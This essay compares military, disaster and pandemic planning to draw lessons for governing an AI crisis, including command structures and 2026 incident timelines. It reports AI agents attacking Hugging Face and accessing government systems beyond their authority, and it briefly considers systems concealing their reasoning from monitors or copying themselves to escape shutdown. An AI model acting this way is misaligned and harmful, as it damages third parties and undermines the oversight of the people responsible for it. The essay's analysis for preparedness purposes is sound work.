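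The Army's reasoning about the battlefield was sensible but limited. One atomic bomb could destroy any large body of troops, so the Army should spread out in units able to fight alone but small enough for the Army to bear losing one. The new division had five battle groups, each with five companies of five platoons. The Army called it Pentomic, combining the Greek for "five" with "atomic". Airborne divisions shrank from about 17,000 soldiers to 11,486.

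In attack, nuclear weapons would blast a gap in the enemy's line, and troops would drive through it in column. Bacevich points out that generals in the First World War had put the same faith in shelling. In defence, the battle groups would hold separate positions three to five miles apart, supplied by aircraft, although an airborne division had only 37 helicopters. An enemy surrounding one of these positions would be a good target for American nuclear weapons, but the weapons would also hit the Americans inside it.

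The Army demonstrated the attack in Nevada in 1955, in an exercise called Desert Rock VI. Tanks and other armoured vehicles waited about two miles from a 30-kiloton explosion, and eight minutes after the blast they were advancing on their objective. The reporters who watched were impressed, but a classified Army report called the exercise "an unrealistic maneuver". Crews had spent days positioning the vehicles, and sat through the explosion with their engines and radios off and their sights taped over. About half a mile from the centre of the blast, radiation forced the leading tanks to turn away from the objective. The more than 100 wheeled vehicles that the force needed for supplies, repairs and the wounded did not take part. According to the Army's own report on a later test, the organizers' main aim was to show the Army at its best, and evaluation came second.

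In fiscal year 1957, more than 43 per cent of the Army's research and development effort went to missiles and nuclear weapons and 4.5 per cent to new vehicles, so most units had to carry out the reorganization's new tactics with old equipment. The reorganization also removed a level of command, which left some division commanders directing 16 units at once. Divisions had too few support troops for continuous fighting, so commanders had to fill the gap with men from combat units. Bacevich concludes that the experiment did the Army "immeasurable harm" and made it worse at the kind of war it soon had to fight in Vietnam.

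The Army abandoned the Pentomic division soon after Kennedy became president in 1961. Generals criticized it harshly afterwards, though most had avoided doing so too openly while its designers were still serving. Paul Freeman thanked God that the Army had never had to go to war with it. Arthur Collins recalled a staff problem in which the planners used a 500-kiloton weapon, about 25 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, somewhere between Stuttgart and Munich. When he asked whether they had any idea of the damage it would do, they dismissed the question.

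Some of the effort was useful. Byler sees the period as a chance to experiment with ways of fighting a nuclear war. By 1959 officers were arguing in the Army's professional journal about whether anyone could use small nuclear weapons on a battlefield. Some of the best of them concluded, without having fought a nuclear war, that the weapons were good only for deterring the other side from using its own. This fits the maxim well, since the plan was bad but the officers learned from studying it. The Army's mistake was to reorganize around the plan before they had finished.

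In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) concludes that the Pentagon should experiment widely with AI but not rebuild its forces around it until soldiers have found it reliable in realistic conditions. This is reasonable, although a list of failed revolutions leaves out the times when preparing early worked, such as the Marines' landings. The Marines also planned for something they had not done before, but they held exercises to find out what was wrong with their ideas, while the Army held exercises mainly for visitors.

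### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, found the same problem in civilian organizations. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he argued that organizations tend to write "fantasy documents" when they must plan for disasters that nobody knows how to handle. These plans persuade regulators and the public that experts have a danger under control, but they offer little guidance to anyone who has to deal with it.

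Lee Clarke had the idea after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, his University of Chicago Press essay on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, describes how he discovered in the public library in Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have a spill plan. In one of its calculations, of every 4,000 barrels spilled, skimming boats would collect 1,000 and beach crews another 1,500, or 62.5 per cent in total. Clarke would call a response successful if it recovered 20 per cent, and he says that no response to a spill in open water had ever done so. In interviews that summer, he found that some of the aircraft and chemicals for treating the oil had been as far away as Arizona when the spill happened.

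The planners had reached their figures by taking what works for a small spill in sheltered water and applying it, with few changes, to a huge one. Clarke thinks planners often do this. Electricity companies, for example, regularly deal with storms but rarely with reactor accidents, so they modeled their reactor accident plans on their storm plans. This let them describe a risk nobody understood as a familiar one. Clarke and Perrow studied one result, the plans for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which never went into full operation. Evacuating the crowded island would have required emergency workers to stay at their posts instead of going home to their families.

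In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) retells its account of the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which covered who would replace managers who died and how the mail would travel. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

According to Guillén, Clarke attributes fantasy documents to regulators, courts, local governments, protesters and consultants, rather than to a few cynical managers. A plan that admits ignorance satisfies hardly any of these groups. Similarly, if a government required an AI company to publish a plan for losing control of a model, the company would find it easier to publish a confident plan than to admit that nobody has dealt with this situation before.

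Clarke's argument has two weaknesses. Guillén notes that Clarke is inconsistent about whether such plans do harm. In places Clarke suggests that they have no effect on how an organization works, but towards the end of the book he says they make it less watchful and less inclined to learn. Guillén suspects that they do cause harm but wanted better evidence. He also notes that Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage, so the book does not show that planning for catastrophes is pointless.

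A more serious weakness in Clarke's argument is that inexperience does not explain his own best examples. In 1979 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and spilled oil for nearly ten months. The device that was supposed to seal it failed, as the one on BP's well did in 2010. According to Clarke, the industry ignored this precedent. His cases share an audience that wanted reassurance and a lack of realistic tests, as does the Pentomic division. A plan for a new kind of crisis can therefore be honest if its writers say which figures come from experience and then try to prove the rest wrong.

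### What small firms add

Research on business planning offers a rough measure of how much novelty reduces the value of planning. *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* (Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa, 2010) pooled 46 studies covering about 11,000 small firms. Firms that planned did better on average, though the advantage was small. It was smaller for new firms, which have little information to plan with and few settled ways of working. It was also smaller in national cultures less comfortable with uncertainty, perhaps because owners there hold on to a plan for too long. Brinckmann and colleagues recommend combining planning with learning, and changing the plan as the facts come in.

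Like the people preparing for an AI critical period, new firms have no planning staff and no past of their own. But other people have opened restaurants before, so someone opening a new one can ask them what rent and wages will cost, and she can change the menu next month if she gets it wrong. The link between planning and performance may also arise because capable managers both plan more and run better firms. The research suggests that planning with little experience still helps a bit, but less than planning with a lot.

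### Covid-19 and the influenza plan

Covid-19 is a closer test because the virus was new, the response involved many separate bodies, and there was no enemy. But it had partial precedents in earlier influenza pandemics and in smaller outbreaks of related coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012.

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the United Kingdom was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024) concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19. The inquiry could compel people to produce documents and give evidence, so its findings rest on more than officials' recollections.

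From 2005 until just before Covid, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that they had contingency plans, that a reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths, and that the chance of a pandemic was 3 per cent a year. They based that chance on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, all of which were influenza.

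The type of disease affected what planners thought possible. Influenza spreads so quickly that tracing contacts does little good once it is widespread. British planners concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that they treated a certain level of illness and death as "inevitable". In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett said that the country had no system of testing, tracing and isolating that it could expand quickly. Ministers neither applied nor adapted the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, and eventually abandoned it.

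That strongly supports the claim that plans are worthless. It also casts doubt on the claim that planning is everything, because British officials had done a lot of planning. But much of that planning taught them little. Scottish officials produced their own risk assessment in 2018 largely by putting Scottish population figures into the British one, and the Welsh government used the British assessment unchanged. Neither had to work out how a pandemic would affect its own population, with its own levels of illness and poverty, which officials would need to know in March 2020.

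The Cabinet Office prepared for major emergencies in general, but the health department led on pandemics in England, although a pandemic affects every part of government. Hallett gives the example of health checks at the border. If the health department had wanted them, it would have needed the Home Office to act, and the trade department and the Foreign Office might reasonably have objected. The health department could not settle such disputes. It also could not make other departments think the problem through in advance, so they started late when Covid arrived.

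In 2016, British officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". According to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, they meant to fix the gaps by 2018, but by June 2020 they had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations. Other exercises in the 2010s had simulated a coronavirus, so some officials had considered a disease similar to COVID-19.

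Cygnus found real faults, but nobody with authority supplied the money and attention needed to act on them. An AI company that holds a tabletop exercise and files the report without acting on it would be in the same position. An easy way to check is to count how many of the recommendations the company has carried out a year later.

### Do preparedness scores predict anything?

One country's failure could be bad luck, but a 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries. It compared their COVID-19 infection and death rates up to September 2021 with their scores on existing measures of preparedness, including the Global Health Security Index, which had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019. The scores had little connection with how countries fared. Trust had a stronger connection, with lower infection rates in countries where people trusted their government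 and one another.

Critics, some of whom had worked on the index, replied that well-prepared countries look worse because they count their cases and deaths better, and that rich countries have more old people. When they instead compared excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) and adjusted for age, countries with higher scores did somewhat better. The *Lancet* researchers had also tried to correct for undercounting and age, so the dispute is partly about statistical method and is hard for an outsider to settle.

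Either way, the scores were a poor guide to individual countries, as the two at the top showed. This isn't very surprising, because the index relied on public information, such as whether a country had published a plan or passed a law, which is better evidence of plans than of the work of planning. Similar scorecards now exist for AI companies' safety policies, and a high score on one probably deserves the same caution.

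### South Korea after MERS

In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea from the Middle East, starting an outbreak that infected 186 people and killed 38. The government was slow to test and at first refused to name the affected hospitals. Afterwards the legislature let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency and strengthened officials' powers to trace contacts, including through phone and bank-card records.

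In December 2019, before anyone in the government had heard of the new virus, South Korean disease specialists held a tabletop exercise in which a Korean family caught an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. Reuters reported in 2020 that the specialists used the exercise to work out how to test for an unidentified coronavirus. In late January officials met about 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station, asked them to make tests and promised quick approval. They approved the first test about a week later. By the end of 2020 South Korea had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from Covid, while Britain, whose population is less than a third larger, had recorded more than 70,000.

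Planning after MERS does not explain all of that gap. Many South Koreans already wore masks when ill, and the country's only land border is closed. Canada had also been through a frightening coronavirus outbreak, SARS in Toronto in 2003, but it fared much worse than South Korea in 2020. By then, some Canadian mask stockpiles had expired. Experience seems to help most when it is recent and has led to lasting preparations.

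### What helped

The long-lead items probably made the most difference. South Korea had the legal power to approve tests quickly, and companies able to make them. Vaccines are an even clearer case. Researchers working on MERS had learned how to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, US government researchers and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The MERS work was useful even though nobody had planned for Covid, because the two viruses have similar spikes.

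Knowledge from earlier outbreaks helped when it applied to the new one. South Korean officials had learned in 2015 that a shortage of tests could lose them control of an outbreak. British officials knew a great deal about influenza, but some of it misled them. Planning for the wrong disease had also left them with assumptions that were hard to tell from knowledge until the virus arrived.

The meeting at the railway station is some evidence that working relations help, since officials could gather the right companies quickly and the companies believed their promise. In Britain, the relations that mattered were between departments and between the four nations' governments, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* lists the number of institutions involved as one of the things that complicated emergency planning. The evidence that practised routines help is the weakest.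 Laboratory staff and contact tracers presumably benefited from practice, but a national exercise every few years is too infrequent to create a habit.

### What smaller AI incidents can teach

A first AI crisis would also be new overall, though parts of it would be familiar. Somebody would have to work out from computer logs what an AI system had done, cut off its access, tell the right people and decide what to say in public. Companies and governments can practise all of these tasks now. They can only use games to practise deciding whether to stop the most valuable project in the world on uncertain evidence.

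Smaller incidents can supply some of the missing experience, as MERS did for South Korea. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave the people who responded practice with several of these tasks. But the Alaskan oil plan was also built on smaller incidents, and their lessons did not carry over. A lesson from a small incident is useful only if the response would still work on the larger problem. Skimming boats can clean up a sheltered harbour but are nearly useless in the open sea, whereas a test that detects a virus in ten people will detect it in ten thousand if there are enough kits.

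Some AI responses are like the test kits. A list of whom to call or a legal duty to report an incident should work whatever the size of the crisis. Others may be more like the skimming boats. Investigators who reconstruct an incident from a model's written reasoning rely on the model to write down what it is doing, and a more capable system working against its operators might not. Revoking a system's passwords works only if the system hasn't already copied itself somewhere else. After each incident, the people who handled it could ask which of the steps that worked depended on the system being clumsy or the damage being small.

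They would also need to share what they learn from incidents with people outside the company. The Marines learned from Gallipoli because the British had published a good deal about what went wrong, and South Korea changed its laws because the public knew about MERS. If a company keeps its incident reports to itself, its competitors and the government will have to learn the same lessons from incidents of their own.

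## Who would be in command?

A general who learns something from a failed attack can order every unit under him to change its methods by the following week. Nobody can give such an order to a group of rival AI companies, or to the governments that would have to deal with a serious failure at one of them. Much of what planning does for an army may depend on unity of command, which soldiers can take for granted when they praise planning and which the maxim leaves out.

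### What a commander does for a plan

Suppose a division has to cross a river at dawn. The staff works out which battalion will use which bridge and when the guns will fire, the commander signs the order, and every unit receives the same version. At four in the morning a patrol reports that the enemy has blown up one of the bridges. The commander picks a ford two miles to the north, the staff sends out a few lines changing the places and times, and the gunners change their targets to match. He doesn't have to ask whether they agree. The battalion that crosses first can accept the risk of being caught in the open because its officers expect the guns to fire on time.

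Eisenhower's advice to throw the old plans out of the window makes sense for commanders, who can have a new plan by evening that everyone will follow. Organizations with no common superior have to negotiate a new plan, which may take weeks, and the old one may be the only thing they have ever agreed on. A written plan could therefore be worth more to them than Eisenhower's advice suggests, although nobody can make them keep to it.

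### Coalition wars

Armies have often had to manage with less than full unity of command. The US Army's first published list of principles of war, in 1921, had "cooperation" where later lists have unity of command.

For most of the First World War, the British and French armies planned together without a common commander. In March 1918, when a German offensive threatened to separate them, the two governments asked the French general Ferdinand Foch to coordinate both armies, and soon afterwards they gave him the strategic direction of operations. Each national commander still controlled his army's tactics and could appeal to his government if he thought one of Foch's orders endangered his army.

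Eisenhower had more authority than Foch, but his was also limited. Around New Year 1945 he ordered his forces in Alsace to pull back, which would have left Strasbourg to the Germans. Charles de Gaulle, who led the French government, told his own general to defend the city anyway. After a tense meeting on 3 January, which Churchill attended, Eisenhower changed the order. More recently, some governments that sent troops to Afghanistan under NATO restricted where the troops could go and what they could do, so the NATO commander had to plan around these restrictions.

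These coalitions still planned and carried out enormous operations. Having their officers work side by side, as the British and Americans did throughout Eisenhower's headquarters, helped them discover most disagreements while there was time to settle them. Planning can evidently be useful when command is only partial, if the planners belong to the organizations that will act and see each other often. AI companies and governments have no comparable shared headquarters.

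### How civil defence copied the army

During the Second World War, governments such as Britain's set up civil defence organizations, modelled on armies, to protect people from bombing. According to Dynes (2000), in *Governmental Systems for Disaster Management*, planners expected an enemy attack and thought that civilians were weak and easily traumatized, so they saw their main job as preventing social breakdown. In the Cold War the United States expanded its civil defence, and many people who had just left the armed forces joined it. The attack never came, but communities still had to cope with local disasters, without much national help. Several states eventually shifted their focus from civil defence to local "emergency management".

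Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli, American sociologists who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, spent decades comparing these assumptions with what people actually did. *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972) drew on the center's studies of more than 100 disasters over seven years. The Pentagon's civil defence agency paid for the report, which disputed much of the agency's own thinking. Planners often expected panic and looting, but these were not the problems communities faced, and many of the actual problems came from the response itself. Dynes and colleagues thought that military people had developed much of the theory of emergency planning for military purposes, and that some former soldiers brought an emphasis on "control" into civilian work, where it did not fit.

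Hospitals are a good example of how a disaster response creates its own problems. Quarantelli (1994) reports in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* that after a disaster the less seriously injured tend to be treated first, and some of the available hospitals go underused. This is probably because people who can still walk go straight to the nearest hospital, and its staff are busy with them when the ambulances arrive. A commander at the scene can't do much about this, because those patients don't ask him where to go. Hospitals can do more if they have agreed beforehand how to share patients.

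Dynes sums up the military model as chaos, command and control, and proposes continuity, coordination and cooperation instead. By continuity he means that most people and equipment are still there and working even after a major disaster. A town's bus company, for example, can move people out of a flooded district under its existing manager, so the town does not need a new evacuation corps with a new chief. Planners who expect chaos create authorities that nobody has dealt with before, and prepare for emergency workers to desert their posts. Dynes would expect a lot of people to help, and would make sure that the workers' families were looked after so that the workers could stay. His confidence may not extend to a radiation emergency like the one Shoreham's planners had in mind, which is less familiar and more frightening than a flood.

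Putting one body in command on paper also doesn't mean it will take command. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, the plans might have allowed the Mexican Army to take over the response in the capital, but the government did not give it the main responsibility.

### Planning without a commander

Quarantelli's first rule for communities is to concentrate on the process of planning rather than on producing a document. He lists eleven preparedness activities, only one of which is writing plans. The others include holding meetings and drills, signing agreements to help one another, obtaining equipment, and building informal links between organizations. All four products of planning appear on his list. This is good support for the maxim's positive claim, because it comes from emergencies in which nobody commanded most of the people involved.

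He also explains why officials resist this advice. Bureaucracies judge themselves partly by the documents they produce, so a finished plan looks like an achievement and a year of meetings does not. Dynes and colleagues go further than Eisenhower on old plans, arguing that an out-of-date plan can be worse than none because it lets people believe they are prepared.

Working relations matter so much because a disaster brings together organizations that have never met. At a massive fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990, a Canadian research team counted 346 organizations that came to the scene or had to pass through the police cordon. Quarantelli points out that such organizations also lose some of their independence. Police may keep a factory's managers off their own site, or the company's head office may take over decisions that local managers usually make. An AI company should expect something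 similar. Its security staff might plan in detail for a model leak, then find that investigators, lawyers and the board are making the decisions the plan had assigned to the security staff.

This research is based mainly on field studies and interviews in rich countries, with no comparison group of similar towns that planned differently. It is also about ordinary disasters. Dynes and colleagues advised planners not to spend time on an event with 10,000 casualties, since a major American disaster was very unlikely to kill more than 100 people. Quarantelli says that catastrophes differ from disasters as much as disasters differ from everyday emergencies, and need somewhat different planning. People preparing for an AI critical period are worried about the kind of event these researchers set aside.

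The reasons to cooperate also differ between a large fire and an AI emergency. Everyone near a fire can see the smoke, and hardly anyone gains by hiding it. An AI company that finds its model attacking someone else's computers may be the only one that knows, and it has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. If the remedy is to stop using the model, the company loses money, and perhaps its lead, while its rivals carry on. Cooperation is probably enough to warn the people affected and repair their systems, because most participants want that done. Getting several companies to stop at once is harder, and would take either an authority they all obey or an agreement they all trust.

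### The case for command

The experience of firefighters is a good argument against giving up on command. In the autumn of 1970, fires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Crews from different departments used different radio frequencies and different names for the same equipment, and some officers had far more people reporting to them than they could track. Congress paid for research on these problems, and that research led to the Incident Command System (ICS).

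Under ICS, the first qualified officer to arrive takes command until another officer takes over. Each person reports to one supervisor, who directs about three to seven people, and everyone uses the same job titles. A small fire needs only a few of these jobs, and the commander fills more of them as the fire grows. The staff write a new action plan for each shift, which is close to what Eisenhower recommended. When several agencies share legal responsibility, for instance when a fire spreads from city land into a national forest, their commanders can form a "unified command". They agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and each keeps authority over their own people.

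In 2003 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt a National Incident Management System (NIMS) built around ICS, and the government made adoption a condition of preparedness grants to states and towns.

Researchers disagree about how well ICS works. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a fire department and found that ICS was more flexible than its organization chart suggests. Officers could reshape the structure quickly and let crews improvise within limits. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters involving federal search and rescue teams. They found that ICS worked best when its users already formed a community and were doing routine work, and they doubted that it could organize the whole response to a disaster. These findings are compatible, since firefighters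 in one department know each other and fight fires routinely.

ICS therefore seems to depend on working relationships and practised routines more than it replaces them. Telling strangers to form a unified command on the day of a crisis will probably achieve little. The system transfers fairly easily within a single company, and Google's engineers based their procedure for handling failures on it. An AI company could adopt the rule about the first officer on the scene, so that the engineer on duty can shut down a misbehaving system without asking permission. Problems that extend beyond the company's authority are harder.

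### Who could act

Five kinds of organization would have to act in an AI crisis. Each could do some useful things within hours but would need the others' help to do the rest.

| Organization | What it could do quickly | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the AI system | Stop the system, cut off its access, read its logs | Repair other people's computers, or make rival companies stop |
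| Cloud provider | Shut off the computers it rents out, preserve records | Judge from outside what a customer's AI system is doing |
| National government | Warn its agencies, investigate, put pressure on companies | Understand the system without the company's help, or command companies abroad |
| AI security institute | Test models and advise ministers | Order a company to stop |
| Affected third party | Disconnect its own computers and warn its users | Identify the system responsible, or stop it at the source |

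Cloud providers could in principle stop many AI systems at once. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in the AI companies that rent their computers, and any of them would hesitate to cut off a customer and partner on suspicion. The customer might also be running the system somewhere else.

Governments have the broadest powers, but few of those powers fit the problem well. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the European Union, but this does nothing about a model that a company is still testing in its own data centres. California requires large AI developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and much sooner if lives are in immediate danger. A report helps officials understand what happened, but it does not require anyone to act. An American president could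 try to use emergency laws written for wartime production or foreign threats, but a company might challenge this in court, and even a quick ruling would take days.

AI security institutes know more about models than any other government bodies but have the least authority. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the center had no permanent director in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring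 it influence and money. In a crisis, a direct line to the White House would be useful if the staff could use it to deliver bad news, but that may be hard when they depend on the White House's goodwill.

### How the incidents of 2026 unfolded

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shows how long it can take to find out who should respond.

- **11–13 July:** AI agents run by OpenAI attack Hugging Face.
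- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a report on the incident. So do METR, a non-profit organization that tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, another non-profit, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

Hugging Face had to respond to the attack without knowing who was behind it, and it told the public three days after the attack ended. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it took another four days to trace them. A single commander over both companies could have asked every team on the first morning whether the agents were theirs. Hugging Face lacked that authority, though it could have sent the same question to the security teams at each large AI company, if it had their names and they were willing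 to check.

The reports took another five weeks. That is quick for a detailed investigation, and independent accounts appeared the same day as the company's own. But outside investigators depend on the company for records, and people at other companies couldn't learn much from the details until late August.

In June, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to an Australian government data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The company may have been slow to notice the access or slow to report it. Better monitoring would fix the first problem, and a legal duty or an agreed contact would help with the second, but Australia could not order an American company to adopt any of these measures. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*,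 the portal was one of several websites that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked.

Anthropic, another leading AI company, disclosed a milder case in October. One of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during tests between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says the department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government. Although this was the most cooperative of the three cases, the public did not hear of it until the autumn.

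In all three cases, the first people to notice had to work out whom to tell. Contact lists go out of date when people change jobs, but they are a kind of written plan that people badly need in a crisis with no commander.

### Washington's Super Intelligence Force

The American government has moved towards central direction since September 2026, but so far with little legal force. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. The companies promise to control their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in outside auditors. Microsoft and Amazon, which run the two largest cloud businesses,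 are not among the six.

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department and the office that manages federal staff. This structure avoids one weakness of Britain's pandemic planning, because if the defence department and the Federal Trade Commission disagree about an AI incident, Clayton can take the matter to Trump, whom both must obey.

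Clayton has no background in technology, but he has some experience of large decisions made quickly, having represented Goldman Sachs as a Wall Street lawyer during the 2008 financial crisis. The force also has more than one objective. Trump told it to keep the United States ahead in AI, and in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report, Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high". In a television interview two weeks later, he called the government "the cop on the beat". The aims of leading and policing will conflict if a leading American company has a dangerous model and a Chinese rival is close behind. A single commander can choose between them, but the companies would like to know his choice in advance.

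After Anthropic's disclosure, the force announced that developers must report incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said he had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and patch their systems. These sound like orders, but in mid-October he was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules.

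Companies may do what Clayton asks anyway, because they want the government's goodwill and helping the victims of an incident costs them little. They would have much stronger reasons to refuse an instruction to withdraw a product that earns billions of dollars. Foch had a similar problem in 1918, since the national commanders followed him most readily when his orders didn't threaten their own armies.

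The force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the defence department, to design a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other incidents. A day after the meeting, three federal agencies that deal with standards and computer security published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during the training of AI systems. The force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after the meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton's responsibilities include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

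On 3 December the force met the companies that had signed the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by the end of December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By the end of January each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The two sides also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography were not an immediate and widespread threat.

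The December dates should make it clearer who is responsible inside each company, so outsiders will know whom to ask. But none of the announced steps settles who decides if a company and the government disagree during an incident. The meetings may matter more than the accord, since they bring the same officials and company representatives together several times before a crisis. They would help more if those people spent an afternoon working through the Hugging Face timeline and asking at each date whom they would have called.

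### A line between Washington and Beijing

No president can command the AI companies of both the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, the United States in a statement reported by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and China through its state news agency, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Xinhua also announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI.

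The channel would be most useful when one country has to persuade the other that it did not order an attack. If AI agents from an American company got into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect the American government. An American official who called within the hour could explain that a company had lost control of its agents and was shutting them down. But the official would first have to know that this had happened. OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to identify its own agents, so the channel to Beijing can be no faster than the reporting system Michael is designing.

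The two governments also have to agree what counts as an incident and who answers the phone, as an investment fund founder told AFP in comments published by The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in the talks with China, while Michael's reporting system belongs to a defence official. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks, leads for China, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report that gives 27 November as the date of the next round. Trade officials have the advantage of knowing each other well after years of tariff negotiations, but they would still need to find someone who understands the computer logs.

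Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Staffs have trouble planning around an oral understanding because each has to guess what the other side thinks was agreed.

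The best precedent is the Washington–Moscow hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Each side knew exactly where its messages would arrive, and operators tested the line every hour, though it gave neither side any power over the other. A channel without that routine is less dependable. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls between named officials would be an inexpensive way to find out whether anyone will answer the AI line.

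## How would anyone know that the crisis had begun?

A hotline is useful only once somebody decides to call. Armies try to settle in advance when to act. Before the First World War, British officials compiled a War Book, which listed what each government department would do as war approached, with many of the telegrams already drafted. The Cabinet ordered the precautionary stage on 29 July 1914, and the remaining measures followed when Britain declared war on 4 August, so nobody had to spend that week arguing about whether the War Book applied.

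The War Book relied on triggers, which are observable conditions, agreed in advance, that set off agreed actions. Without a trigger, a plan can go unused while people wait to be sure. The World Health Organization raised its highest formal alarm about the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020, but few governments had tied any action to that alarm, and many did little until it called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month, and the AI policy groups that write "February 2020" checklists expect people to act late again.

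Triggers don't always work for armies either. In late November 1941 Washington warned its commanders in the Pacific that war was likely. The Army in Hawaii had three alert levels. Its commander, Walter Short, chose the one for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy targets for Japanese pilots on 7 December. The attack itself, though, made it obvious to everyone in Hawaii that the war had begun.

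### Measuring AI-led research

An AI critical period may never bring an event as clear as that. AI could take over research gradually, doing slightly more of it every month. Most people who can see this happening work for the AI companies. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

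Anthropic has published some of this evidence. In September it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic used its own models as raters. But the company had not found a sustained doubling in the pace at which its models improved.

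These two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would take 74 per cent as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic already faces this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger.

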